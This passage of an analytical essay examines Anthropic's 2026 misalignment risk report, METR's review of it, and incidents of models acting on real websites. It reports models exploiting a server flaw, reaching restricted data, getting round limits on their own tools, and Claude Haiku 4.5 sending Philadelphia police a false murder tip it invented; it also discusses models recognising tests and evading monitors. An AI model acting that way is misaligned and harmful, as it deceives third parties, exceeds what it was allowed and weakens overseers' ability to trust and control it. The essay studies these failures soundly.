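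Anthropic's other claims support or complete these. It claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. It also claims that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment. Finally, it claims that it has considered enough routes to harm and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

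The argument about known misalignment does not depend on a low rate. Anthropic claims that the models' known faults come mainly from trying too hard to finish a task, not from hidden goals, and that monitoring would probably catch the worst results. It is therefore relying on the last two factors in the formula.

The incidents both support and weaken this argument. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other copies of themselves or tried to evade oversight. But it traced the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, two forms of misalignment it had already described in system cards, and these did more damage than it had expected. It wrote in September that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, and that its audits before release had given no warning. A developer can therefore know about a behaviour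 for months and still badly underestimate the harm it can do.

The Next Web notes that the August report covers the period to 15 July, about two weeks before Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents. The company admits that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. They might also recognize tests more often than it believes, in which case their measured rates of misbehaviour would be too low. The company also admits that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that misalignment that depends on context may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

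Verbal ratings can also stand for very different numbers. Suppose a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment, that a model with such misalignment would certainly try to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent it. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance that the model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000. HSE would treat either figure as far too high an annual frequency for an industrial accident that could kill thousands.

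Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether Anthropic had left anything out. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but made no redactions. For the incidents themselves, Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

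### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed another group of unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data without permission, and getting round limits on one of the models' own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

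Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

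The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. In a statement, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Bot Mutiny reports.

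Anthropic and the police applied different thresholds. Anthropic's was based on harm, and by that standard it was probably right, since no detective wasted time on the tip and no innocent person came under suspicion. The police based theirs on conduct. They expect to hear promptly about a false tip in a murder case whether or not it does any damage, much as a company must report some safety failures even when nobody gets hurt.

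The impact was low partly because of luck, since the safeguard that worked was a spam filter on the police website rather than one of Anthropic's. The same action could have misdirected an investigation by a police force without such a filter. At the hypothetical rate of one misbehaviour in 100,000 sessions, a model with 10 million sessions a day would send 100 false tips daily, and small harms would quickly add up.

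This case is mixed by the criteria for single cases. The harm was small, and filling in one form takes little planning. But nobody provoked the model, which was doing a routine task. The wider disclosure covers several kinds of website. Anthropic says most of the behaviours share a pattern in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. That makes the finding more important than the damage from any one incident.

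Anthropic's response was consistent with this reading. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it began changing its training. The company judged the impact to be minimal and the finding to be relevant to its decisions, and the two judgements are compatible.

The dates help explain the complaint about delay. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*, the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October. Requiring developers to report incidents as soon as they find them could have shortened this 81-day delay by at most nine days, because Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72.
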